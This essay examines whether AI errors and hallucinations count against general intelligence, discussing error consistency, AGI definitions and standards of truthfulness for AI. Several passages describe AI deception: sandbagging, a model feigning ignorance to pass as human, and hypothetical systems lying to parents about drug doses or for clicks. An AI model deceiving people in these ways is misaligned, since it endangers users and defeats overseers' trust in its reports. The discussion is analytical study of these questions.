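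One question was the melting point of aluminium in degrees Celsius, which is 660. Real people's median answer was 240, and the middle half of their answers spanned 532 degrees. GPT-4's imaginary people gave a median of 660, and the middle half of their answers were all exactly 660. Aher and colleagues call this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspect that it is caused by the later training developers use to make answers helpful and true. The distortion was stronger in models with more of that training. An early version of GPT-3 without that training gave a median of 435 and a wide range of answers.

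GPT-4 had the same trouble with fiction. When asked for a story in which a five-year-old estimates how long a trip to the moon would take, it had her divide 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and get 166 days.

These results are hard to place on a scale of human-likeness. GPT-4 did badly at the task, which was to predict what ordinary people would say, but knowing the melting point of aluminium is not a defect. Part of being a good teacher is knowing which mistakes pupils are likely to make, so the ability to predict human errors is a sign of intelligence, even if making them isn't. A model can predict these errors without sharing them, as GPT-4.5 did when it feigned ignorance to pass as a teenager.

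### The same answer for different reasons

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict the choices people make in psychology experiments. They present the result, also called Centaur, as a general model of human cognition. If it is one, a system that makes mistakes where people do might be thinking the way people think.

Critics have attacked this step. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people make choices. It adds that the same method would probably work on any data with regular patterns, including data unrelated to minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that if researchers compare only outputs, they can rate a system that thinks and one that doesn't as equal.

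The likelihood test supports the critics here. Training made Centaur's choices more like people's, mistakes included, so it would make human mistakes whether or not it thought like a person. Its errors in an experiment quite unlike those it trained on would be more informative. Centaur can still be useful to psychologists who simply want good predictions.

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that rate outlets for reliability. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, describes a version with 50 people and six models in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but people justified theirs by appealing to outside facts, past events and their own experience,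 while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, people also often held back when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, whereas the models gave confident verdicts even when the text they received presented the matter as uncertain.

The difference in confidence is the stronger evidence, because a stated justification may not describe how a model reached its verdict, and people are also poor at explaining their own judgements. Quattrociocchi concludes that a language model cannot represent truth at all. That claim goes well beyond this experiment and is hard to reconcile with the probes that could often tell true statements from false ones inside a model. The experiment does show that a model and a person can reach the same verdict in different ways. If that is true of correct verdicts, it is presumably true of mistaken ones too.

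### Do two systems fail on the same items?

Two students who both score 80% may have missed the same questions or completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure the difference with a statistic called error consistency. It has two steps:

1. Work out how often two systems with accuracies p and q would agree by chance, where agreeing means that both are right or both are wrong: expected = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).
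2. Compare this with how often they do agree: κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If both are right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If they agree on 90% of the items, then

κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69

On a test of 100 items, this means each system made 20 mistakes, 15 of them on the same items. By chance they would have shared only four. A κ of 1 means they failed on exactly the same items, and 0 means no more overlap than chance.

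Geirhos and colleagues applied this to people and to image-recognition programs. In one experiment, they used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. One of the programs, CORnet-S, was meant to work like the brain's visual system. The others in the table are ordinary ones.

| Pair | Average κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.08 |
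| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.71 |

The programs failed on the same pictures as each other, but their errors overlapped with people's hardly more than expected by chance. CORnet-S's errors were no more like people's than those of the ordinary programs.

The gap seems to have narrowed since then but not closed. *LAION-C* (2025) found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and newer vision models, but it used different pictures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalyzed a later set of results from Geirhos and others and added margins of error. People still agreed with each other more than models agreed with people, but the margins were too wide to say which models were the most human-like.

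Error consistency is a better test of human-likeness than a list of familiar mistakes, because it covers every item and allows for chance. But if one system calls a cat a dog and another calls it a car, they count as agreeing, since both are wrong. As accuracy approaches 100%, there are also too few errors to compare. A high value doesn't prove that two systems work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that use different methods but always produce the same list. A low value is more conclusive, because systems that used the same method should have trouble with the same items.

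But a different method isn't necessarily worse. The κ between two people is only 0.33, even though both can see.

### Which errors are informative

An error on a new problem would be informative if it came from a method that also gets many other problems right. Gauss makes this kind of error in Turing's story. He misses the number that breaks the pattern only because he has found a shortcut that the other children haven't.

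A researcher can check for such a method by changing the problem. In one of Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles, the number of bats in a cave doubles every day and the cave is full after 60 days. The puzzle asks when the cave was half full. The correct answer is day 59, but the tempting answer is day 30. If the number instead triples every day and the question is when the cave was a third full, the correct answer is still day 59. A system that had merely memorised the old mistake might say 30, while one that used the human shortcut of dividing the time as if growth were steady would say 20. An answer of 20 would be fair evidence that the system applies a rule to new cases, though 59 would be evidence of a better rule.

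Errors that are not human-like need the same care. *Jagged Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, describes a problem that Apple researchers gave to language models. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. How many does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the kiwis makes no difference. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this than on the same problems without them.

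A model that subtracts the five small kiwis has shown that it doesn't fully understand the question. The mistake counts against it for that reason, not because it is unhuman, and a child who made it would lose the mark too. Mitchell also describes a program that learned to classify pictures of skin lesions and was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones. No dermatologist would make that mistake, but it matters because what the program had learned about rulers would be no help with a patient.

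Other strange errors reveal much less. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had trouble counting letters because it received text in chunks. People have similar quirks. They see two equal lines as different lengths if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards, even after measuring them. An intelligent machine with a different kind of camera might find this baffling, but it would be wrong to conclude that people can't understand length.

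Mitchell's main worry is that such failures are unpredictable. An examiner needn't check whether a person who can do advanced mathematics can also do basic arithmetic, because they nearly always can, but it isn't safe to assume the same of a machine. This is a good reason to test machines more widely than people before relying on them, but a weaker reason to deny that they are intelligent, because the unpredictability is partly due to people having much more experience of predicting each other.

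The invented table at the start gave a generally intelligent system a 50% chance of a human-like error and a 5% chance of any other error. Those numbers fit a system that resembles people. One with different senses, memory and training might still get 45% of the problems right, but make human-like errors 10% of the time and other errors 45% of the time. If the judge expects that sort of intelligence, a human-like error shouldn't change her odds that the system is generally intelligent, since unintelligent systems also make one 10% of the time. Any other error roughly halves those odds, whereas under the table's numbers it divided them by 17.

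## Do hallucinations rule out general intelligence?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes avoiding hallucinations among the requirements for AGI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that AGI has already arrived. They don't think hallucinations disqualify current AI, because people make confident mistakes too.

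### Four points out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues count a machine as AGI if it has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at using them. They take their list of ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory by studying which mental test scores correlate, and it underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

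Memory retrieval is worth ten points, six for fluency, such as quickly listing uses for a pencil, and four for avoiding hallucinations. One sample question is about the key strategy that Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. He never campaigned in South Africa, so the right response is to say that. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 4 of 6 for fluency and 0 of 4 for avoiding hallucinations. The zeros mean that the models hallucinated often, not that they made up every answer.

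GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lost, only 4 were due to hallucinations, while 10 were due to its inability to store lasting memories of new experiences.

If a later system gets full marks for everything else but still gets 0 of 4 for hallucinations, it scores 96 and isn't AGI by this definition. But one point is for drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, and a system that failed only at that would score 99 and wouldn't be AGI either. The definition requires avoiding hallucinations only in the sense that it requires everything on the list.

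Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights would be reasonable and that a total can hide a serious failing. Their example is a system that scores 90 but has no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

They are also wary of a common remedy for hallucination, letting a model search the web or a database before it answers. They think this hides the model's inability to use its own memory reliably. That seems a little harsh, because a person is not less intelligent for looking up Napoleon's campaigns, and to do so she must first realise that she doesn't know the answer. A model shows some of the same awareness if it searches only when it needs to, but not if it searches before every answer.

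### How much a zero matters

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the ten scores, because being excellent at some things can then make up for being hopeless at others. He uses a family of averages instead:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, each out of 100. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise uneven scores more. At p = 0 Fourati uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, and at p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. His final measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24, whereas their ordinary averages in his paper are 27 and 58. (He used a slightly different total for GPT-5.)

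This looks as though it should penalise hallucination heavily, but it doesn't. The system that is perfect apart from its hallucinations still gets 6 of 10 for memory retrieval, or 60 out of 100, so its geometric mean is

(100⁹ × 60)^(1/10) ≈ 95

That is only one point below its ordinary average. The result changes completely if avoiding hallucinations counts as an eleventh ability and memory retrieval covers only fluency.

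| Method | Hallucination as part of retrieval | Hallucination as an eleventh ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 96 | 91 |
| Geometric mean | 95 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 94 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 0 |

Fourati's final measure would fall from about 95 to below 40. The system's behaviour is the same in both columns, so the score depends on how the examiner groups the abilities. Psychologists group them by how people's scores correlate, but a model's scores needn't follow the same pattern. GPT-5, for example, got most of the points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucinations.

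Fourati's scores also depend on how he handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with a tiny number. This gives GPT-5, which scored zero for memory storage, a geometric mean of 16 instead of 0. If the tiny number were a thousand times larger, GPT-5's score would double to about 32, although the model would be no better at anything. Fourati is right that a plain total can hide a crippling weakness, but his method can't show whether hallucination is such a weakness.

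### The case that AGI has arrived

Chen and colleagues think general intelligence requires breadth, meaning abilities in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for their university, UC San Diego, they argue that it doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind or better-than-human ability. They then look for evidence at three levels:

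1. At the Turing-test level, a system can hold an adequate conversation and has basic literacy.
2. At the expert level, it can win gold medals in academic olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries.

They say that the best language models meet the first two levels, and that few people meet the third. They infer the models' intelligence from behaviour, much as people infer each other's.

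On hallucination they are brief. They say that it is becoming less common and that "it does not in any case disqualify general intelligence", because people are prone to false memories, biases and illusions and often assert them confidently. Their argument has two premises:

1. People often state falsehoods confidently.
2. People are generally intelligent.
3. So confidently stating falsehoods doesn't rule out general intelligence.

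The conclusion follows, and it refutes the view that a single hallucination proves a machine isn't AGI. But someone who says that models hallucinate *too much* can accept both premises. People forget things, yet a person who forgot every conversation as soon as it ended would have a serious impairment. The comparison with people therefore needs evidence about how often people make things up and whether they do it in the same way as models.

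### How people make things up

In one memory test, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "tired" and "dream". Later, they may be sure they saw a related word that wasn't on the list, such as "pillow". The World Economic Forum's *Our brains sometimes create 'false memories'* (2017) describes an experiment in which people were confident but wrong about 20% of the time. When they were confident and right, blood flow increased to the hippocampus, an area important for memory. When they were confident and wrong, a different region became active, one that researchers associate with a sense of familiarity.

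The 20% isn't comparable with the hallucination rates of language models, because psychologists design memory tests to produce false memories, just as Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to draw false answers from GPT-3. The test shows that healthy people can be confident of things that never happened. It also suggests that a person's brain may respond differently to true and false memories even when she feels sure of both. This is a little like the finding that probes could often tell true statements from false ones inside a language model, although the model might state either.

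False memories of this kind may be a side effect of something useful. Medical Xpress (2014) reports research by Kathryn Hunt and Lars Chittka, who found that people who were good at learning rules and sorting objects into categories were also more prone to false memories. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that making things up may be an inherent feature of advanced intelligence, because both people and machines have to fill gaps in incomplete information. But Hunt and Chittka's result is a correlation, and doesn't show that anyone needs false memories to be good at sorting objects. Filling a gap with a guess also doesn't require presenting the guess as fact, just as a detective can name a suspect without claiming to have seen the murder.

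The question about Napoleon is closer to another human error, "over-claiming", which the psychologist Delroy Paulhus studied by asking people how familiar they were with a list of names and terms, some of which he had made up. The real items matter as much as the invented ones, as these hypothetical results show.

| | Claims to know real items | Claims to know invented items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
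| Cautious person | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Boastful person | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

By the simplest measure, the two people are equally good at telling real items from invented ones, but the boastful person is readier to claim knowledge. Likewise, a model that describes Napoleon's South African campaign might be unable to distinguish it from a real one, or it might tend to answer anyway. An examiner could check by also asking about Napoleon's Egyptian campaign, which was real. A model that denied both would avoid inventing a campaign but would show little knowledge of Napoleon.

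Doctors use the word "confabulation" for something more severe. A comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who say it may be defined as "honest lying". A confabulating patient gives a plainly false account without knowing it is false. David Duffy, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often causes confabulation. He doesn't think such deficits show that someone lacks general intelligence.

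A patient who invents what she did yesterday may still be able to play chess or follow an argument. Her case supports Chen and colleagues better than ordinary false memories do, because she makes things up a great deal. But she would lose points on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and a doctor would be right to say that her illness had taken away some of her abilities. If intelligence comes in degrees, she can be generally intelligent and still fall short of a healthy, well-educated adult. Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from how much ability each requires for general intelligence.

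### Noticing when one may be wrong

In their reply to Chen and colleagues, a shorter version of which also appeared in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say they think reliability under uncertainty is central to general intelligence. They cite the experiment in which people often held back from judging a news outlet when the evidence was mixed, while language models gave confident verdicts. They also cite medical tests in which models kept answering correctly when key information was missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. Getting the right answer without the information needed to work it out suggests that a model is relying on something other than the patient's case.

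Their point about uncertainty doesn't depend on how many mistakes a system makes. Suppose two researchers each write a report with 20 claims, one of which is wrong. One researcher marks three claims as doubtful, including the wrong one, so a careful reader has three to check. The other sounds equally sure of everything, so the reader has to check all 20. Both researchers are 95% accurate, but the first has a much better idea of what she knows.

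There is some evidence that people are better at this than models were in 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and language models estimated their scores before and after a test. Trent Cash, who led the study, says that people who expected 18 correct answers and got 15 would typically lower their estimate afterwards to about 16, which is still overconfident but less so. If anything, the models tended to become more overconfident, even after doing badly.

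Those models are now out of date, and some of the latest ones decline far more often when they don't know an answer. Still, the study tests something that Chen and colleagues' comparison leaves out. People and models are both overconfident, but the models were worse at correcting their overconfidence after seeing how a task went.

A machine that can't tell when it is guessing also has a practical problem, even if nobody else reads its answers. Suppose it is writing a program and invents the name of a function that doesn't exist. If it suspects the name might be wrong, it can look it up before using it. If it doesn't, it may write another hundred lines that depend on the function. It might still recover when the program fails to run, but many mistakes don't produce an error message. Noticing doubt therefore helps a system complete other tasks, including long ones, as well as warn users about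 possible errors.

Persistent, unnoticed hallucination is fair evidence against general intelligence, because most kinds of thinking need the ability to notice one's own mistakes. It isn't proof, since people often fail to notice their mistakes too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also don't give a figure for how much self-knowledge is enough.

### Are people and models two black boxes?

Some critics think Chen and colleagues were wrong to compare people and models by their behaviour. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) says the comparison treats both as "black boxes" that can be judged only by their output. He calls this symmetry "fictitious" because nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, and the idea of intelligence comes from human beings, while engineers built language models and know their basic principle, which is to predict the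 next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this principle explains what the models do, so there is no need to suppose they are intelligent. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

No machine could meet that requirement if its designers understood the machine well enough. Vannacci's rule would also seem to imply that a person had never been intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained everything she does in terms of brain cells. Explaining how something works doesn't usually show that it isn't happening. For example, a chess program can find the best move even though engineers can explain every step it takes.

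"Predicting text" also probably explains less than Vannacci suggests. The phrase describes what developers train a model to do, not how the model does it. A student whose only aim is to pass an arithmetic exam might memorise answers or learn to add, and knowing her aim wouldn't reveal which she had done. Johnson quotes Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, as saying that researchers have built capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

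The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, makes a more careful version of the objection. He compares judging intelligence to judging whether a piece of fruit in a shop was grown. A quick look is normally enough, but it would be much weaker evidence if many people had been working hard to make things that looked like fruit and some of these might be on sale. Similarly, we can reasonably draw conclusions from what another person says because we know that she has a human brain and isn't reading answers off a phone, but what we know about a language model is quite different.

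Maudlin is right that a judge should use everything she knows about a system, not just its answers, and this applies to false answers as much as true ones. When a person describes a campaign that never happened, we naturally suppose that she has confused it with a real one. A model that does the same might have made a similar mistake, or it might have written the sort of answer that usually follows such a question. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher, objects in the same discussion that "hallucination" is an ambiguous word, because models pick the wrong statistical association rather than misperceiving or misremembering anything. If she is right, the fact that people have false memories isn't a good excuse for models' false answers.

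But a different cause isn't enough to disqualify a machine. If it were, nothing could be intelligent unless it worked like a person. The judgment should depend on how the failure affects everything else the system can do, and testing the system on new problems is still the best way to find that out.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. Developers have trained models to produce language that looks thoughtful, so such language doesn't show any thought behind it. This is a serious problem for tests of how a system sounds, including the Turing test, but less of one when the answer can be checked in some other way. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that writes code that runs has done more than sound like a programmer.

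He also says that a model which passes the bar exam only behaves as if it knew the law, and that it doesn't do even that in some ways that matter in practice, such as valuing truth. An invented citation is good evidence for the second claim. It doesn't show that the model lacks legal knowledge, because a lawyer who invented a citation might still know a lot of law.

### Which people should machines match?

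Chen and colleagues compare models with individual people. Johnson quotes their conclusion that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard, but they say a score of 100 represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on their list. Such a person is more unusual than a typical graduate, but the standard doesn't require a machine to match the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults.

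These choices can change the verdict on the same machine. Suppose an examiner asks questions that rest on false assumptions, like the one about Napoleon, and counts how often each candidate accepts those assumptions. The figures are invented.

| | History | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Well-educated adult | 25% | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Historian | 2% | 30% | 31% | 21% |
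| The best expert in each field | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Machine | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The machine makes fewer of these mistakes overall than any single person in the table, including the historian, but in each field it does worse than that field's expert. It therefore meets the standard of matching a person, but not the standard of matching a historian on history, a doctor on medicine and a lawyer on law. No human being could meet the second standard, so it can't be a test of whether a machine has human-level general intelligence. That standard can seem natural because people usually take medical questions to a doctor, so they rarely see how readily she would accept a false claim about Napoleon.

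A fair comparison would also give people and machines the same questions, access to reference works and instructions about guessing. A person answering from memory may reasonably say she would have to check, and in ordinary life she could. The human baseline for TruthfulQA came from one researcher who had the internet, so it is weak evidence about any of the groups in the table.

A scale with several levels avoids the need to choose one group for comparison. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the levels Morris and colleagues proposed at Google DeepMind, and quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". On such a scale, a machine could match most adults at avoiding hallucinations without matching experts. This is more informative than a yes or no, but it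 doesn't settle which level should be called AGI.

### Who moved the standard?

Quattrociocchi and two colleagues accuse people who announce AGI of changing what the term means. One of the two, Valerio Capraro, says in a summary reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) that the term originally required robustness, generalisation and reliability, and that recent claims rely on benchmark performance instead.

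This is partly true. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which requires success across a very wide range of environments, and Ben Goertzel's work, which stresses open-ended learning. A high score on a few fixed tests falls well short of either. But Gubrud's use of the term in 1997 was already close to the economic definitions that Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat as a later departure. He meant systems that could reason with general knowledge and do nearly any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence.

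Their complaint that researchers rely too much on behaviour also gets little support from Legg and Hutter, whose formula measures only the rewards an agent earns and ignores how it works inside. An unreliable agent scores lower when its mistakes reduce its rewards, but an agent that was often wrong would lose very little if its mistakes rarely had that effect. The early idea of AGI included reliability to that extent, but it didn't include expressing the right amount of doubt.

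Chen and colleagues treat the Turing test as the lowest of three levels and put more weight on expert work, so their case does not rest on the test alone. A better criticism is that they apply their own definition unevenly. It starts from the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. But when critics object that models have no bodies, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring a body reflects an "anthropocentric bias". Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found this puzzling, since their definition is itself based on what humans can do.

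Chen and colleagues, by contrast, accuse sceptics of asking more of machines than of people. Chen says that people in the debate often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence and expect AGI to know everything. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues also criticise industry leaders for basing standards, such as perfect reliability, on what is profitable.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats each new hallucination as proof that AGI hasn't arrived. It is less fair to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who ask for reliability but not perfection. Still, they don't say how reliable a machine would have to be, so no result would oblige them to change their minds. Critics could always point to the remaining mistakes, however rare.

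The accusation has more force against Hendrycks and colleagues' requirement of 100 points. Very few people can have mastered everything on the list, and someone who is slow at simple tasks or bad at music would fall short. If a person can be generally intelligent with a score of 90, it is odd to deny that a machine with 96 is. But Hendrycks and colleagues published their requirement before any machine came close to meeting it, partly because they thought the meaning of AGI kept shifting.

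ARC Prize had said in advance that its games couldn't settle whether a system is AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard when it declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI.

Gary Marcus co-wrote both *A Definition of AGI*, which sets a fairly definite standard, and the reply to Chen and colleagues, which sets a vague one. Even the more definite standard leaves room for argument, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying one fixed set of questions, and they expect different examiners to arrive at somewhat different scores. Two examiners could agree that a machine had invented one campaign in its answers to 50 questions and still disagree about whether it had earned its four points.

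## Should truthfulness be part of the definition or a separate standard?

Hendrycks and colleagues made avoiding hallucinations part of their definition of AGI, though it earns only a few points. Other people would leave truthfulness out of the definition but still insist on it before anyone uses the machine. There are three main views:

- On the *definition view*, an untruthful machine isn't AGI.
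- On the *ability view*, AGI must be able to find out what is true and to notice when it doesn't know. Whether it then tells anyone the truth is another matter.
- On the *conduct view*, truthfulness is a standard for acceptable use, like a driver's duty to stop at red lights, and has nothing to do with intelligence.

### The best case for each view

Including truthfulness in the definition makes most sense if AGI means a machine that can do people's work, because much of that work consists of telling others things they will rely on. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI system that reviews the scientific literature and is sometimes overconfident, because readers give bold claims higher ratings. A careful scientist couldn't trust the review, though many of its claims might be accurate and insightful. So the system might be unable to replace a human reviewer even if it knew more than any of them.

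Spies and swindlers have general intelligence even though they lie, so a definition of AGI that requires truthfulness is flawed. Such a definition could also be dangerous. If a very capable machine didn't count as AGI because it lied, a safety rule that covered only AGI would not apply to it, even though such machines are where the rule is most needed.

The ability view avoids this problem. Under it, the swindler counts as intelligent, and noticing one's own doubts, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider central to general intelligence, still carries weight. Its weakness is that examiners see only what the machine does, and it may not be trying. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word "sandbagging" for deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best one available. A good performance on a new problem is therefore fairly strong evidence of ability,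 but a bad one may have causes other than inability.

The main argument for the conduct view is that sensible standards of truthfulness vary. Evans and colleagues say that people may want stricter standards for a system that gives legal information than for one that recommends TV shows. They also want the standards to rise as AI improves. A definition of AGI shouldn't vary in these ways. If it did, the same machine could count as AGI when it recommends TV shows but not when it gives legal information, or could stop being AGI because a competitor had released a better system.

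However, truthfulness does have something to do with intelligence. It would be unreasonable to blame a machine for a falsehood that no machine could have recognised, so a fair standard of conduct has to take ability into account. The ability and conduct views are also compatible, because someone can look for the ability when deciding whether a machine is AGI and demand truthful conduct before letting it advise patients.

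### What a liar has to know

An ability is something a system can do, and a disposition is something it tends to do. A system that tends to lie may still be very capable, because lying itself takes ability. Suppose a dealer wants to sell a car with a cracked engine. To hide the crack, he has to know it is there, guess what the buyer will check, and remember what he has told her. A dealer who didn't know about the crack might invite her to look under the bonnet.

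A successful lie can therefore be evidence of accurate beliefs and a good understanding of other people. But a falsehood can be very effective even if nobody involved knows that it is false. Evans and colleagues describe how this could happen when a developer trains a system to attract clicks:

1. The system writes some headlines, including a few unusual ones.
2. The developer counts how many people click on each.
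3. Training makes headlines like the popular ones more likely, and the process starts again.

If readers click on appealing falsehoods, the system will learn to write them. It may barely understand what makes a statement true or false, and the developer may not have considered that the system could deceive anyone.

Evans and colleagues call these falsehoods lies too. They define an AI "lie" as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. One way to recognise such a lie is to ask whether the statement would have changed with whatever benefited the speaker, but hardly at all with the facts. This definition is useful for preventing harm, but a lie of this kind is poor evidence that the system knew the right answer. To find that out, an examiner needs to see whether the system can give the right answer when it has a reason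 to.

### One wrong dose, three causes

Suppose a parent asks a system how much of a drug to give a child who weighs 18 kg. The invented drug's daily dose is 10 mg for each kilogram, split into two equal doses. The child should therefore have 180 mg a day, or 90 mg at a time. The system has all this information and can do the arithmetic, but it tells the parent to give 180 mg at a time. It could have done this in three ways:

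- by mistake, because it forgot to divide by two;
- by guessing, because it didn't do the calculation and gave a number that sounded likely;
- on purpose, because its training had rewarded it for selling more of the drug.

| Cause | Definition view | Ability view | Conduct view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Counts against AGI, though only slightly if such errors are rare | Counts against AGI to the extent that the system can't avoid or notice such slips | Unacceptable if a system of its kind should have avoided it |
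| Guess | Counts against AGI | Depends on whether it knew it was guessing | Unacceptable without a warning |
| Lie | Counts heavily against AGI | Doesn't count against AGI | Unacceptable |

The guess is the hardest case for the ability view. If the system didn't realise it was guessing, it lacked a very important ability. If it did realise, but answered anyway because most tests don't penalise wrong answers, it had the ability and didn't use it.

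The parent sees "180 mg" in every case. An examiner could learn more by asking about other children.

| Child's weight | Correct dose | Forgets to halve | Guesses | Lies to parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 kg | 60 mg | 120 mg | 180 mg | 120 mg to a parent, 60 mg to a pharmacist |
| 18 kg | 90 mg | 180 mg | 180 mg | 180 mg to a parent, 90 mg to a pharmacist |
| 24 kg | 120 mg | 240 mg | 180 mg | 240 mg to a parent, 120 mg to a pharmacist |

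The guesser stands out because its answer doesn't depend on the child's weight. The liar is harder to catch. If only parents ask, it looks like the system that fails to halve the dose, and if only pharmacists ask, it appears to make no mistakes. Evans and colleagues worry in particular that a system that talks to each user separately could lie to the people who know least about a subject and tell experts the truth. A clever liar could also disguise its lies as ordinary mistakes, as Turing's machine did with its wrong sum. So testing a system's statements can sometimes, but not always, separate the three causes.

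### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't require anyone to identify why a system said something false. They considered requiring honesty instead, but thought it would be too hard to check. A developer who wanted to get away with deception could build a system whose beliefs nobody could read. A group might also mislead people without any one member lying. If a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false, the company has arguably lied even though she hasn't. A large network of AI systems could mislead people in the same way.

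They therefore want AI to avoid "negligent falsehoods". A statement is negligent if it was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this at the time. Why the system made the statement doesn't matter, so the wrong dose could be negligent whether it was a mistake, a guess or a lie.

One way to judge negligence is to compare a system with others that do similar work. Suppose a system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. If nearly every other sales system would have given a more accurate answer or answered "I don't know", the claim was negligent.

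Another way to identify negligent statements uses two accuracy scores, each from 0 to 1. Evaluators give one score, using everything known by the time they investigate. A group of benchmark AI systems gives the other, to measure what AI could reasonably have worked out. A statement is negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold. The table uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.3.

| Statement | Evaluators' score | Benchmark score | Negligent? |
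|---|---|---|---|
| "Give 180 mg at a time", when the correct rule is easy to find | 0.01 | 0.05 | Yes |
| "This drug is safe to take with aspirin", a week before a study finds that it isn't | 0.05 | 0.90 | No |

The standard compares a system with AI in general because a company could otherwise escape blame by releasing a system too weak to recognise falsehoods. The standard also rises without anyone having to rewrite it. As the benchmark systems improve, they recognise more falsehoods, so a claim that was once excusable can later count as negligent.

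Evans and colleagues also want serious falsehoods to count for much more than small inaccuracies. They suggest measuring how bad a statement is by

(1 − accuracy)^a

where a higher value of a puts more weight on the worst statements. Suppose one system makes a single statement that is certainly false, with an accuracy of 0, and another makes four statements with an accuracy of 0.75 each. When a is 1, both have a total of 1. In a forum discussion of the paper, Evans and colleagues suggest a value of 4 as a best guess. The first system's total is still 1, but the second's is now

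4 × 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.016

so the one clear falsehood counts 64 times as much as the four doubtful statements together.

### Why machines might face stricter rules than people

People often state falsehoods through negligence, and most of these are legal. One reason Evans and colleagues give for expecting more of AI is that much of what discourages people from lying works less well on machines. Laws against falsehoods often require an intention to deceive, which a machine may not have. A machine also needn't care about its reputation. A person would normally need helpers to deceive a million people, and any of them might expose the plan, but a machine could do it alone.

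The second reason is that strict truthfulness rules may have fewer drawbacks for machines than for people. Developers may eventually be able to build systems that meet a standard very few people could. Evaluators can test a machine before release and check records of what it says afterwards, but recording everything a person says would be intolerable. People also have a stronger claim to be allowed to lie, because a ban would threaten their privacy and freedom of speech.

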